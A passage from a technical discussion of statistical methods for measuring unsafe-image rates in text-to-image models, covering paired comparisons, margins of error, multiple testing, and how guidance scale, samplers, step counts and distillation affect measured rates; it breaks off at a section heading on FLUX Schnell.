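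Treating the images as independent can make a difference on only a few prompts look like strong evidence that one model is worse overall. Suppose two models each make 20 images for each of 50 prompts. Their labels are identical for 48 prompts, but on the other two, model A always gives unsafe images and model B never does. McNemar's test on the images has 40 discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and gives a p-value below one in a billion. If we instead calculate the difference in unsafe rates for each prompt and average over the 50 prompts, model A's rate is 4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. Model A is worse on those two prompts, but they are too few to show that it is worse in general.

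An experiment by Friedrich and colleagues shows how much the margin depends on the analysis. They tried to make a model safer by removing an "unsafe direction" from the numerical form of each prompt. On the 256 prompts with 16 seeds each, the unsafe rate went from 15.58% to 16.82%, an increase of 1.24 points. If r is 0.49 in both runs, the margin for that increase is:

| How one treats the two runs | 95% margin |
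|---|---|
| Separate samples of prompts | 4.6 points |
| Independent images | 1.6 points |
| Same prompts, new seeds | 1.1 points |

The paper concludes that removing the direction didn't lower the rate, and that conclusion holds under all three. The last row suggests that removing it may even have raised the rate on these prompts, though with the lowest possible r, 0.28, the margin would be 1.4 points. A margin for new prompts would also need to include how much the effect varies between prompts, which requires the individual labels.

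Extra seeds help more in estimating a difference than a single rate, because pairing results by prompt removes much of the variation between prompts and leaves the noise from seeds. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. Two language models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing, or 8 points with it. Averaging over many answers per problem as well as pairing reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

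For a fixed number of images, it is still best to use as many prompts as possible, with one image per prompt. According to Miller's sample-size formula, when unsafe rates are near 15% and ρ is 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 1,100 prompts, and a 1-point difference requires about 10,000. Without pairing, each model would need twice as many.

### When matching seeds helps

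Using the same seeds for both models raises ρ further if the same noise produces similar images in both. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found that independently trained models turned the same noise into nearly indistinguishable images on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, and that Stable Diffusion models also gave similar images from the same seed. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found this similarity across quite different network architectures, but all the models were trained on CIFAR-10 and used deterministic samplers.

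With a stochastic sampler, the noise injected during sampling has to match too. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), images that shared this noise had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.02 for images that didn't. Sharing the starting noise made little difference. None of these studies measured how much shared noise raises the correlation between safety labels, so the benefit for comparing unsafe rates is unknown.

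Matching seeds is easiest when comparing a safety method with the unmodified model it is built on. But it can mislead if someone chose the prompts because the unmodified model failed on those seeds. Even a method that only scrambled the noise would then seem to make the model safer.

Two models with different latent sizes can't usefully share noise, just as a stored seed is no use at another image size. Generators that build an image token by token have no starting noise, and some hosted models don't accept a seed. In these cases, giving every model "seed 42" doesn't match their noise. It also makes each model's rate depend on the quirks of one seed, which no longer cancel when the models are compared, so fresh seeds for each prompt are better. The models can still be given the same prompts.

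### The same settings or each model's defaults

*Keep It CALM* (2026), which proposes a safeguard against several kinds of harm, uses the same sampler, seeds and 50 steps for all its methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For other models, it uses each model's native settings. *SP-Guard* (2025), which tests a similar safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 only, also fixes the number of steps at 50.

It makes sense to test a safety method with fixed settings, because any systematic difference must then come from the method. Default settings are better for finding out which of two models would give its users more unsafe images, since most users probably never change them.

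Giving two different models the same sampling settings doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. When *Haste Makes Waste?* cut models designed for many steps from their default to 16, almost all of its measures of unsafe content rose, so a common step count can penalize one model more than another. If each model runs at its defaults instead, a difference may come from the guidance scale in a company's sample code rather than from the model. Running the full test both ways may be too expensive, but even a few hundred prompts at the second configuration could show whether the ranking is sensitive to the settings.

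Safety methods also have settings of their own, so a table has to state them. For Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), *SP-Guard* includes four configurations.

No choice of settings makes two models equally good at drawing what a prompt describes. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models that can generate images. On 50 crudely worded prompts from the forum 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled images or images containing only text 80% of the time, while none of the five language models did so more than 4.5% of the time. The safety detector classified 99.4% of the garbled and text-only images as safe. The measured unsafe rate for Stable Diffusion could therefore hardly have exceeded 20%, even if every other image had been unsafe.

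The damage was almost as common with harmless versions of the same prompts, so unsafe words didn't cause it. When the researchers translated another set of prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models had an unsafe rate of zero because they couldn't process Chinese. That rate is accurate for users who write prompts in Chinese, but it is weak evidence of what the models can produce.

### A trend across 17 models

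Friedrich and colleagues also plot the unsafe rates of 17 text-to-image models by release date. The rates rise by about 6 points a year, with a Spearman correlation of 0.58 between date and rate (p = 0.015). The Spearman correlation uses only rank order and runs from −1 to 1.

The paper doesn't name the 17 models or give their settings and seeds. It says that its roughly one million generated images were 512 by 512 pixels and were sampled in 50 steps. Each image took only about half a second, which suggests that these settings mainly describe the researchers' own fairly small models. So it isn't clear whether the 17 models all ran with the same settings or each used its own defaults.

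Either choice could affect the trend. If all 17 models ran at 512 by 512 pixels, the newer ones designed for larger images might have produced odd results. If each model used its own defaults, part of the rise could come from changes in those defaults over the years.

More images per model wouldn't make the trend much more certain, because it is estimated from only 17 models. The p-value is valid only if those models are independent, but successive versions from one company often share training data and methods. If the 17 models were equivalent to only eight independent ones, the same correlation would give p ≈ 0.13. Even if all 17 are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.1 to 0.8. If the ordinary linear correlation is also about 0.58, the rise could be from 1 to 11 points a year.

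The trend is decent evidence that newer models in this collection tend to score worse on a mostly adversarial test. As Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that safeguards have weakened, because better image quality alone can raise the measured rate. When they fine-tuned seven of their own models on about 3,000 attractive images, all judged safe, every model's unsafe rate rose, by 4.0 to 9.6 points. In the 17-model comparison, nudity stayed flat while self-harm rose, which they take as a sign that companies filter nudity more than other content.

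Publishing the settings and the label for each prompt would allow a stronger test. Researchers could then compare each model with its predecessor from the same company on the same prompts, once with the same settings for both and once with each model's defaults.

### The best of ten methods

Papers on safety methods usually compare several at once and highlight the lowest rate. Even if ten methods have the same true rate, their measured rates will differ by chance. With 1,000 shared prompts, one image per prompt, a true rate of 15% and a ρ of 0.5, the lowest measured rate will on average be 1.2 percentage points below the mean of the ten and 2.5 points below the highest.

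The safest method may not rank first in a comparison. If its true rate of unsafe images is 1 percentage point lower than the rate shared by nine other methods, it ranks first only about 42% of the time. With a 2-point advantage, it ranks first about 81% of the time.

Testing every pair of methods creates further false positives. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared significantly different in 19% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%. With ten methods and 45 pairs, at least one false positive would appear about 63% of the time.

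The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It lowered the false positive rate in the simulation to 4%. In a real comparison of six language models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether there is any difference among the models. For safe/unsafe labels, this can be done with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two methods.

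*Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) has a typical table, which compares eight versions of Stable Diffusion without margins of error. The overall unsafe rates include 7% for its own method, SafePatch, 11% for SafeGen and 12% for SLD. If each rate came from one image for each of I2P's 4,703 prompts, with a ρ of 0.5, SafePatch's lead would be clear even after correcting for all 28 pairs. The order of SafeGen and SLD would still be unclear, because the margin of error for their difference would be 0.9 points and rounding could account for most of the 1-point gap.

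*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that leaderboards without standard errors or confidence intervals can mislead readers. A margin of error for each method isn't enough to rank them either. Wang points out that two similar models can be much easier to tell apart from each other than from a very different third one, which separate margins can't show. Miller suggests reporting each method's difference from a baseline with its own interval, along with the correlation between their scores.

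An evaluator can show how uncertain the ranking is by resampling the prompts a thousand times, ranking all the methods each time, and reporting each method's range of ranks, such as "first to third". The share of resamples in which the leader stays first is not the probability that it is the best method, because every resample reuses the results that put it ahead, including any luck in them. Rerunning the top few methods on new prompts and seeds removes that advantage.

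## How guidance scale changes the unsafe rate

If two studies run the same model at different guidance scales, the scale may account for part of the gap between their unsafe rates. The formula for classifier-free guidance, which uses this scale, gives some idea of how it might affect the rate.

During training, the software deletes the prompt from a random share of the examples, so a single network learns to make predictions both with and without a prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.x predicts the noise in an image instead of a velocity, but the formula works the same way for both. Let ε(x, c) be the prediction for a noisy image x with prompt c, and ε(x, ∅) the prediction with an empty prompt. In the usual notation, which Schramowski and colleagues also use, the sampler follows

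ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) ],

where s is the guidance scale. The part in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. One can also write the formula as a weighted sum, (1 − s) · ε(x, ∅) + s · ε(x, c).

At s = 0, the prompt has no effect on the image. At s = 1, the sampler uses only the prompt prediction. At s = 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it takes 7.5 times the prompt prediction minus 6.5 times the no-prompt prediction. If the two predictions for some number in the latent image are 0.24 and 0.20, the sampler uses 0.50, which is far above both.

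Some papers number the scale differently. Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024), in *SafeCFG*, write

ε̂ = ε(x, c) + η · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) ],

and call η the guidance scale. Since η = s − 1, their 0 is the usual 1, and their 7.5 would be the usual 8.5.

### A sharpened distribution, roughly

People usually explain guidance as sharpening. A noise prediction is approximately proportional to the slope of a log probability, ε(x, c) ≈ −σ ∇ log p(x | c), where σ is the noise level. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the slopes with and without the prompt is ∇ log p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that prompt c belongs to image x. Guidance multiplies this difference by s, so the sampler follows the slope of

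log [ p(x) · p(c | x)^s ].

Guidance raises the probability of images that fit the prompt unusually well. Suppose two images are equally common without a prompt, and one fits the prompt twice as well as the other. At s = 1, the better-fitting image is twice as likely to appear as the other, and at s = 7.5 it is 181 times as likely.

This is only approximately true of the finished pictures, because the sampler applies the formula to noisy images. A noisy image could still turn into many pictures, so its fit with the prompt is an average over them. Guidance raises that average to the power s, but to produce the sharpened distribution, it would have to raise each picture's fit to the power s before averaging.

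Guided sampling can differ a lot from sampling the sharpened distribution. Suppose half the pictures that could come from one noisy image have a fit of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while all those that could come from a second noisy image have a fit of 0.5. Both average 0.5, so guidance weights the two noisy images equally. Under the sharpened distribution with s = 7.5, the first would get 41 times as much weight as the second. The difference disappears as the sampler removes the noise, but by then the composition is already set.

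### What sharpening predicts

For the unsafe rate, the sharpening idea leads to a simple formula. Sort a prompt's possible images into safe and unsafe ones, and suppose that all images within each group fit the prompt equally well. Then

L_i(s) = (1 − s) · L(0) + s · L_i(1),

where L_i(s) is the log-odds of the prompt's unsafe probability at scale s, ln( p_i / (1 − p_i) ), and L(0) is the log-odds without any prompt. It has the same form as the guidance formula itself.

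A higher scale should therefore raise p_i if the prompt makes unsafe images more likely than no prompt, and lower it otherwise. If 2% of images are unsafe without a prompt, increasing s from 1 to 7.5 would raise a prompt's unsafe rate from 3% to 32%, or lower it from 1% to 0.01%. Real changes are probably less extreme, since images within a group don't all fit the prompt equally well.

Prompts that name harmful content, such as "a bloody battle", should produce unsafe images more often at higher guidance scales. A higher scale may remove incidental harm, such as an occasional nude figure in the background of a market scene, because nudity makes the image fit the prompt less well. But the unsafe rate can also rise for prompts that don't name harmful content. Most of Stable Diffusion's images for "Japanese body" showed nudity, for example, so a higher scale should make it even more common.

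If this is right, a higher scale pushes the p_i toward 0 and 1, and the per-image and any-of-K rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.1, and a higher scale changes these to 0.9 and 0.02. The per-image rate rises from 35% to 46%, while the any-of-10 rate falls from 83% to 59%. The intraclass correlation r also rises, from 0.27 to 0.78, so a value measured at one scale may be wrong for planning a study at another.

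All of this is a prediction. To test it, we would need to run the same prompts at several guidance scales, with at least ten shared seeds per prompt, and generate a batch of images from an empty prompt to measure the starting point. The experiments below give only averages over prompts, so we can use them to check whether the average unsafe rate moves in the predicted direction, but not whether the p_i spread apart.

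### The evidence for Stable Diffusion

Pan and colleagues tested ordinary guidance at seven scales as a baseline for their own safety method. They divided the I2P prompts into three groups and used NudeNet to detect nudity and Q16 to detect illegal activity and violence. The last column shows image quality on harmless captions, measured by FID (lower is better).

| Guidance scale | Nudity | Illegal activity | Violence | FID |
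|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 29% | 39% | 30.3 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 35% | 43% | 9.3 |
| 3.0 | 53% | 34% | 44% | 9.8 |
| 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 43% | 11.4 |
| 6.0 | 56% | 35% | 44% | 12.9 |
| 7.5 | 61% | 36% | 45% | 14.2 |
| 9.0 | 60% | 37% | 45% | 15.5 |

They write that harmfulness often increases with the guidance scale. That is clearly true for nudity, but most of the increase happens below a scale of 3. Between 3 and 9, the nudity rate rises by 7 points and the other two rates rise by 3 points and 1 point.

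The first row uses the plain prompt prediction, with no guidance applied, because the paper's own method changes only the no-prompt prediction and gives exactly the same results there. The other rows may not follow the paper's formula. Hugging Face's Diffusers software turns guidance off at any scale of 1 or below, so entering 0 there also gives the plain prompt prediction, while entering 7.5 gives the usual 7.5. The scales in the table could therefore all be off by one compared with other papers, but the trend would go in the same direction.

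Pan and colleagues don't name the model for this table, but the results at a guidance scale of 7.5 almost exactly match their results elsewhere for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also don't give image counts or margins of error. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts 931 sexual prompts in I2P. If Pan and colleagues generated one image per prompt, a rate near 60% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The dip from 53% to 51% could then easily be chance, while the rise from 53% to 60% probably isn't.

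The nudity rate at guidance scale 0 may be an underestimate. The FID there is three times as high as at 1.5, so many of the images must be poor, and NudeNet can't flag a body it doesn't recognize. Some of the jump from 11% to 31% may therefore come from better-drawn bodies rather than more nudity.

The violence and illegal activity rates may change so little because Q16 flags many harmless images at every scale. Some prompts may also become riskier while others become safer, as the sharpening formula predicts, so that the changes offset each other in the average.

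*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared two guidance scales on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using four sets of prompts. It counted an image as harmful if Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The margins in the table assume one image per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between the labels at the two scales.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Scale 7.5 | Scale 10 | Change in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
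| I2P | 4,703 | 42.2% | 44.9% | +2.7 | 1.4 |
| T2VSafetyBench | 3,443 | 58.3% | 59.5% | +1.2 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 904 | 52.3% | 54.2% | +1.9 | 3.3 |
| CoProv2 | 1,000 | 28.2% | 27.0% | −1.2 | 2.8 |

Only the increase on I2P is larger than its margin. The unsafe rate fell only on CoProv2, a set of severe prompts written by language models, where we would expect sharpening to raise it. That decrease is within its margin, so it is little evidence for or against this expectation.

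Together, the two experiments suggest that the exact scale matters little for Stable Diffusion 1.x between about 6 and 10, where the unsafe rate typically seems to change by two or three points. Many studies use a scale in this range. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, used 7.5 for every I2P prompt. Below 3, the scale matters much more, at least for nudity.

Guidance scale sweeps that hold both prompts and seeds fixed seem to be rare, particularly for newer models. It would be risky to assume that those models respond like Stable Diffusion 1.x.

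### A sweep too small to show a trend

*ART* (2024) tested guidance scales of 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 and 12.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each scale and category of harm, it used 51 prompts and generated five images per prompt. It dropped the prompts that text classifiers flagged as unsafe and reported the share of the remaining prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. An image counted as unsafe if any of six detectors flagged it. The paper describes the effect of the settings on this rate as "very random" and suggests that it depends on the training data.

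A simpler explanation is that the samples were too small. In a larger run at a guidance scale of 7.5, the any-of-5 rate for self-harm was 62%, and 88% of the prompts passed the text classifiers. If the same share passed here, about 45 of the 51 prompts would remain at each scale, so each rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Even if guidance scale had no effect, the highest of the five rates would be about 17 points above the lowest on average.

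If the unsafe rate was 62% at one guidance scale, the rate at another would have to be about 25 points higher or 28 points lower for the sweep to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Xiang and colleagues measured changes of at most 2.7 points, although those were in per-image rates. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability would have required about 1,500 prompts at each scale.

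The prompts also differed at each scale, so a change in the rate could come from a riskier list rather than the scale. The calculation above allows for this if each list is a random sample, but the margins are wider if prompts within a list resemble each other. Running the same prompts at every scale would have roughly halved the number needed, assuming the usual correlation of about 0.5. The sweep rules out only very large effects, such as a rate that doubles or halves between 2.5 and 12.5, so it isn't evidence that the scale has no effect.

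### Negative prompts and safety guidance

A negative prompt is a description of what the picture should not contain. The software puts it in place of the empty prompt, so for a negative prompt N the formula becomes

ε̂ = s · ε(x, c) − (s − 1) · ε(x, N).

At s = 1, the negative prompt has no effect. Its weight is −6.5 at s = 7.5 and −9 at s = 10. A study that adds a negative prompt to a few-step model with built-in guidance, and runs the model at s = 1, therefore hasn't tested the negative prompt.

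Another problem with the guidance sweep in *ART* is that its experiments used a long negative prompt, meant to improve image quality, that included "horror" and "disgusting". The weight on the negative prompt goes from −1.5 at a scale of 2.5 to −11.5 at 12.5. Higher scales therefore pushed images more strongly both toward the prompt and away from horror, and these effects may partly cancel each other in categories such as shocking images.

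A negative prompt can itself be a safety measure. Schramowski and colleagues used their list of harmful concepts as a negative prompt and cut the unsafe rate on I2P from 39% to 18%. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at its strongest setting cut it to 9%. They note that the two methods often change images by similar amounts.

Both methods subtract something from ordinary guidance. A negative prompt subtracts (s − 1) · [ ε(x, N) − ε(x, ∅) ], which is s − 1 times the direction toward the unwanted content. SLD follows

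ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅) − γ ],

where γ is a weighted version of the same kind of direction. It is zero wherever SLD judges that the prompt isn't leading toward the harmful concepts. Relative to the prompt's pull, the push from a negative prompt has a strength of (s − 1)/s, or 50% at a scale of 2 and 87% at 7.5. With SLD the ratio stays the same at every scale, because s multiplies both parts. According to Li and colleagues, the same is true of SEGA, a related method, and of their own.

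In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, SLD's unsafe rate rose on all four prompt sets when the guidance scale went from 7.5 to 10. It rose from 12.7% to 15.4% on I2P and from 15.7% to 19.0% on Unsafe Diffusion. They also tested their own variant of SLD, which at each step steers the image away from only the category of harm closest to the prompt. Its rate on Unsafe Diffusion rose from 9.8% to 14.5%, a relative increase of about 48%, compared with about 4% for the unmodified model.

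For some prompts, the safety term may not fully cancel the prompt's harmful influence on the image, and a higher scale would amplify what remains. Very high scales can also cause artifacts, which Q16 may flag, but SLD's FID on harmless captions barely changed (52.1 at scale 7.5 and 53.3 at scale 10).

Pan and colleagues found that, with their own method, a higher guidance scale instead lowered the unsafe rate. The method replaces the no-prompt prediction with one that resembles the prompt's harmful content, so guidance pushes away from that content when the prompt is harmful and works normally when it isn't. As the scale went from 0 to 9, the nudity rate fell from 11% to 4% and the violence rate from 39% to 12%. These results may somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness, because Pan and colleagues took some of their training prompts from I2P and also tested on I2P. Still, there is good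 reason to expect a decrease, because the method's formula makes the push away from harmful content stronger as the scale rises.

A safety method's advantage can therefore depend on the guidance scale used in the test. A researcher who compares SLD with a method of the second kind at only one scale can't know whether the gap would be the same at another.

Ordinary guidance acts from the first step, while SLD's weak, medium and strong settings start only after 15, 10 and 7 steps, to preserve the composition. Li and colleagues describe prompts that trigger memorized unsafe images, where the picture settles within about the first five steps, so later safety guidance has little effect. A higher guidance scale might make this more common. This effect can't explain the increases Xiang and colleagues found, because they used SLD's maximum setting, which starts immediately.

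The wording of the safety concept can affect the unsafe rate far more than the scale does. On 500 sexual prompts at a guidance scale of 7.5, Xiang and colleagues measured a nudity rate of 67.2% without SLD. SLD reduced the rate to 3.2% when its safety concept contained only the sexual keywords, but only to 48.8% when it contained all 20 keywords from the seven categories. With only the "hate" keywords, the rate was 72.4%, slightly higher than without SLD. They argue that the directions for different kinds of harm partly cancel each other, and that pushing away from one kind can push toward another.

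### Why a scale of 3.5 can mean different things

FLUX.1 Dev normally runs at a guidance scale of 3.5, less than half of Stable Diffusion's 7.5. It doesn't follow that its guidance is weaker. Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, trained this model by guidance distillation. In that kind of training, a student network learns to reproduce in one call what a teacher network needs two calls to compute:

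v_student(x, c, g) ≈ v(x, ∅) + g · [ v(x, c) − v(x, ∅) ],

where the right-hand side comes from the teacher and g is the scale. The student receives g as an input, much like the prompt. When a user sets g to 3.5, the software doesn't multiply anything by 3.5, and the network produces whatever it learned to associate with that number. If the user picks a scale outside the range seen in training, the formula no longer says what to expect.

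The student also makes no separate prediction without the prompt, so a negative prompt can't be used in the usual way. Users can still run the student twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with the negative prompt, and combine the two results with the ordinary formula. There are then two guidance scales, the student's own and the one in the formula, so a study that reports only "a guidance scale of 3.5" is ambiguous.

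Even without distillation, the same guidance scale can have different effects in different models, because s multiplies a difference whose size varies between models. Suppose two models both produce unsafe images 2% of the time without a prompt, and at s = 1 a certain prompt raises this to 3% for the first model and 6% for the second. By the log-odds formula, the first model reaches 32% at a scale of 7.5, while the second reaches 52% at only 3.5, so guidance is stronger in practice in the second model despite its lower scale.

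The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, barely changes with the guidance scale, so it is a poor substitute for the scale when matching models. In the sweep by Pan and colleagues, it was 0.39 on harmless captions at every scale from 1.5 to 9, while the nudity rate on harmful prompts nearly doubled. Two models with equal CLIP scores could therefore be at very different points on their curves of unsafe rate against scale. Running each model at three or four scales takes more images, but it shows whether one model is safer throughout or only at a particular scale.

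## How samplers, step counts and few-step distillation change the unsafe rate

The guidance scale changes the path from noise to picture. The sampler and step count determine how accurately the software follows that path and whether it adds noise along the way.

Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write several common samplers as one formula. A step from noise level t to a lower level s is

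x_s = √α_s · x̂ + √(1 − α_s − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · z,

where x̂ is the network's estimate of the finished picture, ε̂ is its estimate of the noise, z is fresh random noise, and α_s rises toward 1 as the picture gets cleaner. The samplers differ in σ, the amount of fresh noise:

- DDIM sets σ to zero, so it is deterministic.
- DDPM, an older sampler, replaces part of the noise at every step.
- The sampler for latent consistency models (LCMs), a type of few-step model, replaces all of it.

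If a step raises α from 0.5 to 0.6, noise still makes up 0.4 of the variance afterwards. With DDIM, all of that noise was already in the image. With DDPM, a third of it is new, and with the LCM sampler, all of it is new.

### Changing only the sampler

Deterministic samplers approximate the same path, so from the same starting noise they should approach the same picture as the steps get smaller. Euler's method treats the path as straight within each step, which gives an error roughly proportional to the step length. For example, if dx/dt = −x and x starts at 1, the exact value after one unit of time is 0.368. Euler's method gives 0.316 with 4 steps, 0.356 with 16 and 0.364 with 50.

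DPM-Solver and similar samplers use more than one prediction to estimate how the path bends. In the toy example, with eight evaluations of the equation, a simple method of this kind gives 0.373 and Euler's method gives 0.344. A study that switches samplers but keeps the step count therefore also changes how accurately the sampler follows the path.

With enough steps, two deterministic samplers should turn the same seed into almost the same image, and the detector's label should change only for images near its threshold. With few steps, the images can differ visibly. The unsafe rate should settle at a fixed value as the number of steps grows, but it could rise or fall toward that value.

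With a stochastic sampler, the image from a given seed keeps changing as the step count rises. Going from 16 to 50 steps uses more random numbers, so the same seed usually produces a different image. The distribution of images should still converge, and so should each prompt's unsafe probability p_i. With a perfect network and very small steps, DDIM and DDPM would give the same p_i, because both keep the correct distribution of noisy images at every noise level. In practice, the p_i may differ somewhat because real networks make errors and guidance alters their predictions.

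Few studies seem to have measured how the unsafe rate varies by sampler. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) attacks models that were modified to forget a concept. At the same step count, its attack success rates with DDIM, LMS and PNDM were within about 1 percentage point of each other, while more steps raised the rate. All three samplers are normally deterministic, so these results are not evidence about stochastic samplers.

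Most studies use only one sampler per model. Schramowski and colleagues used LMS, a method that reuses earlier predictions, for all their experiments. Han and Lee used DDIM with 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, but an Euler sampler with 28 steps for 3.0. A difference between their rates for 1.5 and 3.0 could therefore come from the model, the sampler or the step count. A direct test would probably need only about 1,100 prompts, run once with each of two samplers, to detect a 3-point difference.

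### Fewer steps on the same model

The best evidence on step counts comes from *Haste Makes Waste?*, in which Lior Ziv and Mahmood Sharif tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX models. They found I2P too mild, so they drew 1,000 random prompts from NSFW-56k, a set of sexually explicit prompts. They made five images per prompt with different seeds and labeled them with NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion safety checker. They ran NudeNet at its default threshold of 0.2 and counted exposed breasts, buttocks, genitalia and anuses.

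One study cut Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from its default of 28 steps to 16, and FLUX Dev from 50 to 16. It repeated the test on a version of each model that had undergone concept erasure, which means fine-tuning a model to stop producing a concept, in this case nudity. The erasure methods were ESD and EraseAnything, a newer method for models like FLUX.

| Model | Detector | Default steps | 16 steps | Change in points | 95% margin |
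|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large | NudeNet | 24.3% | 24.9% | +0.6 | 1.4 |
| SD 3.5 Large | Safety checker | 54.2% | 55.7% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| FLUX Dev | NudeNet | 25.6% | 28.1% | +2.5 | 1.4 |
| FLUX Dev | Safety checker | 61.1% | 61.2% | +0.1 | 1.4 |
| SD 3.5 Large with ESD | NudeNet | 8.2% | 8.6% | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| SD 3.5 Large with ESD | Safety checker | 38.9% | 40.7% | +1.8 | 1.5 |
| FLUX Dev with EraseAnything | NudeNet | 8.2% | 10.0% | +1.8 | 1.0 |
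| FLUX Dev with EraseAnything | Safety checker | 45.5% | 48.6% | +3.1 | 1.5 |

The paper doesn't give margins of error. The margins in the table are for the same prompts with fresh seeds. They use intraclass correlations between 0.2 and 0.5, estimated by fitting a beta distribution to each pair of per-image and any-of-5 rates. Reusing the seeds would narrow the margins, and generalizing to new prompts would widen them.

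All eight changes are increases. Four are clearly larger than their margins, and a fifth is about as large as its margin. Both detectors labeled the same images, so this is closer to four independent results than to eight. Fewer steps probably raise the rate a little, but for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the NudeNet result alone would be no evidence of a change.

The any-of-5 rates are less consistent. The safety-checker rate fell from 85.7% to 84.2% for FLUX Dev and from 71.9% to 71.4% for Stable Diffusion with ESD. Both changes are within margins of about 2 to 3 points, so they don't show that fewer steps made either model safer. Of the six increases, only the rise in the NudeNet rate for FLUX Dev with EraseAnything, from 25.5% to 30.8%, is well outside its margin.

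Ziv and Sharif found a similar pattern for violence, using T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts with Q16 as the detector. The rate rose from 62.3% to 64.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 54.6% to 55.5% for FLUX Dev. The percentages are consistent with a set of 1,407 prompts, which would give margins of about 1 point. This time the increase is clear for Stable Diffusion but not for FLUX, so neither model seems consistently more sensitive to the step count.

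They also made 200 images at each step count from a single prompt for an erotic photo of a woman, using the same seeds each time, and used CLIP to measure how close each image was to the word "nudity". For FLUX Dev, the average similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at 8 steps. This result is hard to relate to an unsafe rate, because the experiment used only one prompt and a similarity of 0.26 doesn't correspond to any particular amount of nudity.

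Using fewer steps mostly increased the unsafe rate, though the paper's abstract describes the increase as consistent. Between 16 steps and the usual 28 or 50, the rate changed by at most about 3 points, much less than it changed between detectors on the same images.

### How a few-step model learns to skip steps

An ordinary model usually produces poor images in four steps, because the sampling path bends too much within each step. Distillation trains a student model to take these long steps accurately. The student often has the same architecture as the slower teacher and starts from its weights.

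**Adversarial distillation** adds a network that learns to distinguish the student's images from real ones. The student learns to produce images that this network classifies as real, while also matching the teacher. Stability AI used one such method, adversarial diffusion distillation, to turn Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large into Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Black Forest Labs made FLUX Schnell with a variant that works on compressed images and learns from pictures the teacher generated.

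**Consistency-based distillation** uses the fact that all points on one path lead to the same picture. If f is the student's prediction of the finished picture, then

f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s)

should hold for any two noise levels t and s on the path. Training compares the predictions at two nearby noise levels and reduces the difference between them. If the student learns this well, it can go from pure noise to a picture in one call.

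SCFM, a related method, trains the student so that one long step ends where two shorter steps would. Ziv and Sharif used it to distill FLUX Dev into their own four-step student, because Black Forest Labs hasn't said which model it distilled to make FLUX Schnell.

Few-step distillation often also builds guidance into the student model, as guidance distillation did for FLUX Dev. But Turbo and Schnell don't take the guidance scale as an input, and the companies haven't published the scale they used in training. A user who runs Turbo with guidance "off" therefore still gets guided images, at an unknown strength.

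### Students compared with their teachers

Ziv and Sharif ran the students on the same 1,000 explicit prompts, with four steps and five images per prompt.

| Model | NudeNet, per image | NudeNet, any of 5 | Safety checker, per image | Safety checker, any of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% | 81.5% |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo (student) | 32.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
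| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 25.6% | 55.7% | 61.1% | 85.7% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8% | 63.9% | 70.7% | 90.2% |

Both students have higher rates than their teachers on all four measures. Even without pairing, the margins of error on these differences for new prompts would be about 3 points for the per-image rates and 3 to 4.5 points for the any-of-5 rates. All the differences are larger than their margins, so chance in the prompts and seeds can't explain them.

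The higher rates also don't come only from images near the detector's threshold. Ziv and Sharif measured an image's severity by its highest similarity to any of the safety checker's unsafe concepts. Turbo produced 77% of the Stable Diffusion images with a severity above 0.25, more than three times as many as its teacher.

However, a student can differ from its teacher in guidance scale as well as step count. Ziv and Sharif ran FLUX Dev at a guidance scale of 3.5 and its student at 5, which is within the range recommended for SCFM. A higher scale should push images closer to an explicit prompt, so it could account for part of the 7-point gap in the NudeNet rate. Running FLUX Dev at 5 would have shown how much. Nobody outside Stability AI can match the scales for Turbo, because its built-in scale is secret.

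Explicit images in the distillation data are a less likely cause, at least for the FLUX student. Ziv and Sharif trained it on a public collection of popular images after removing those with more than a negligible score for explicit content, which left more than 90% of the collection.

#### Why FLUX Schnell is a difficult case

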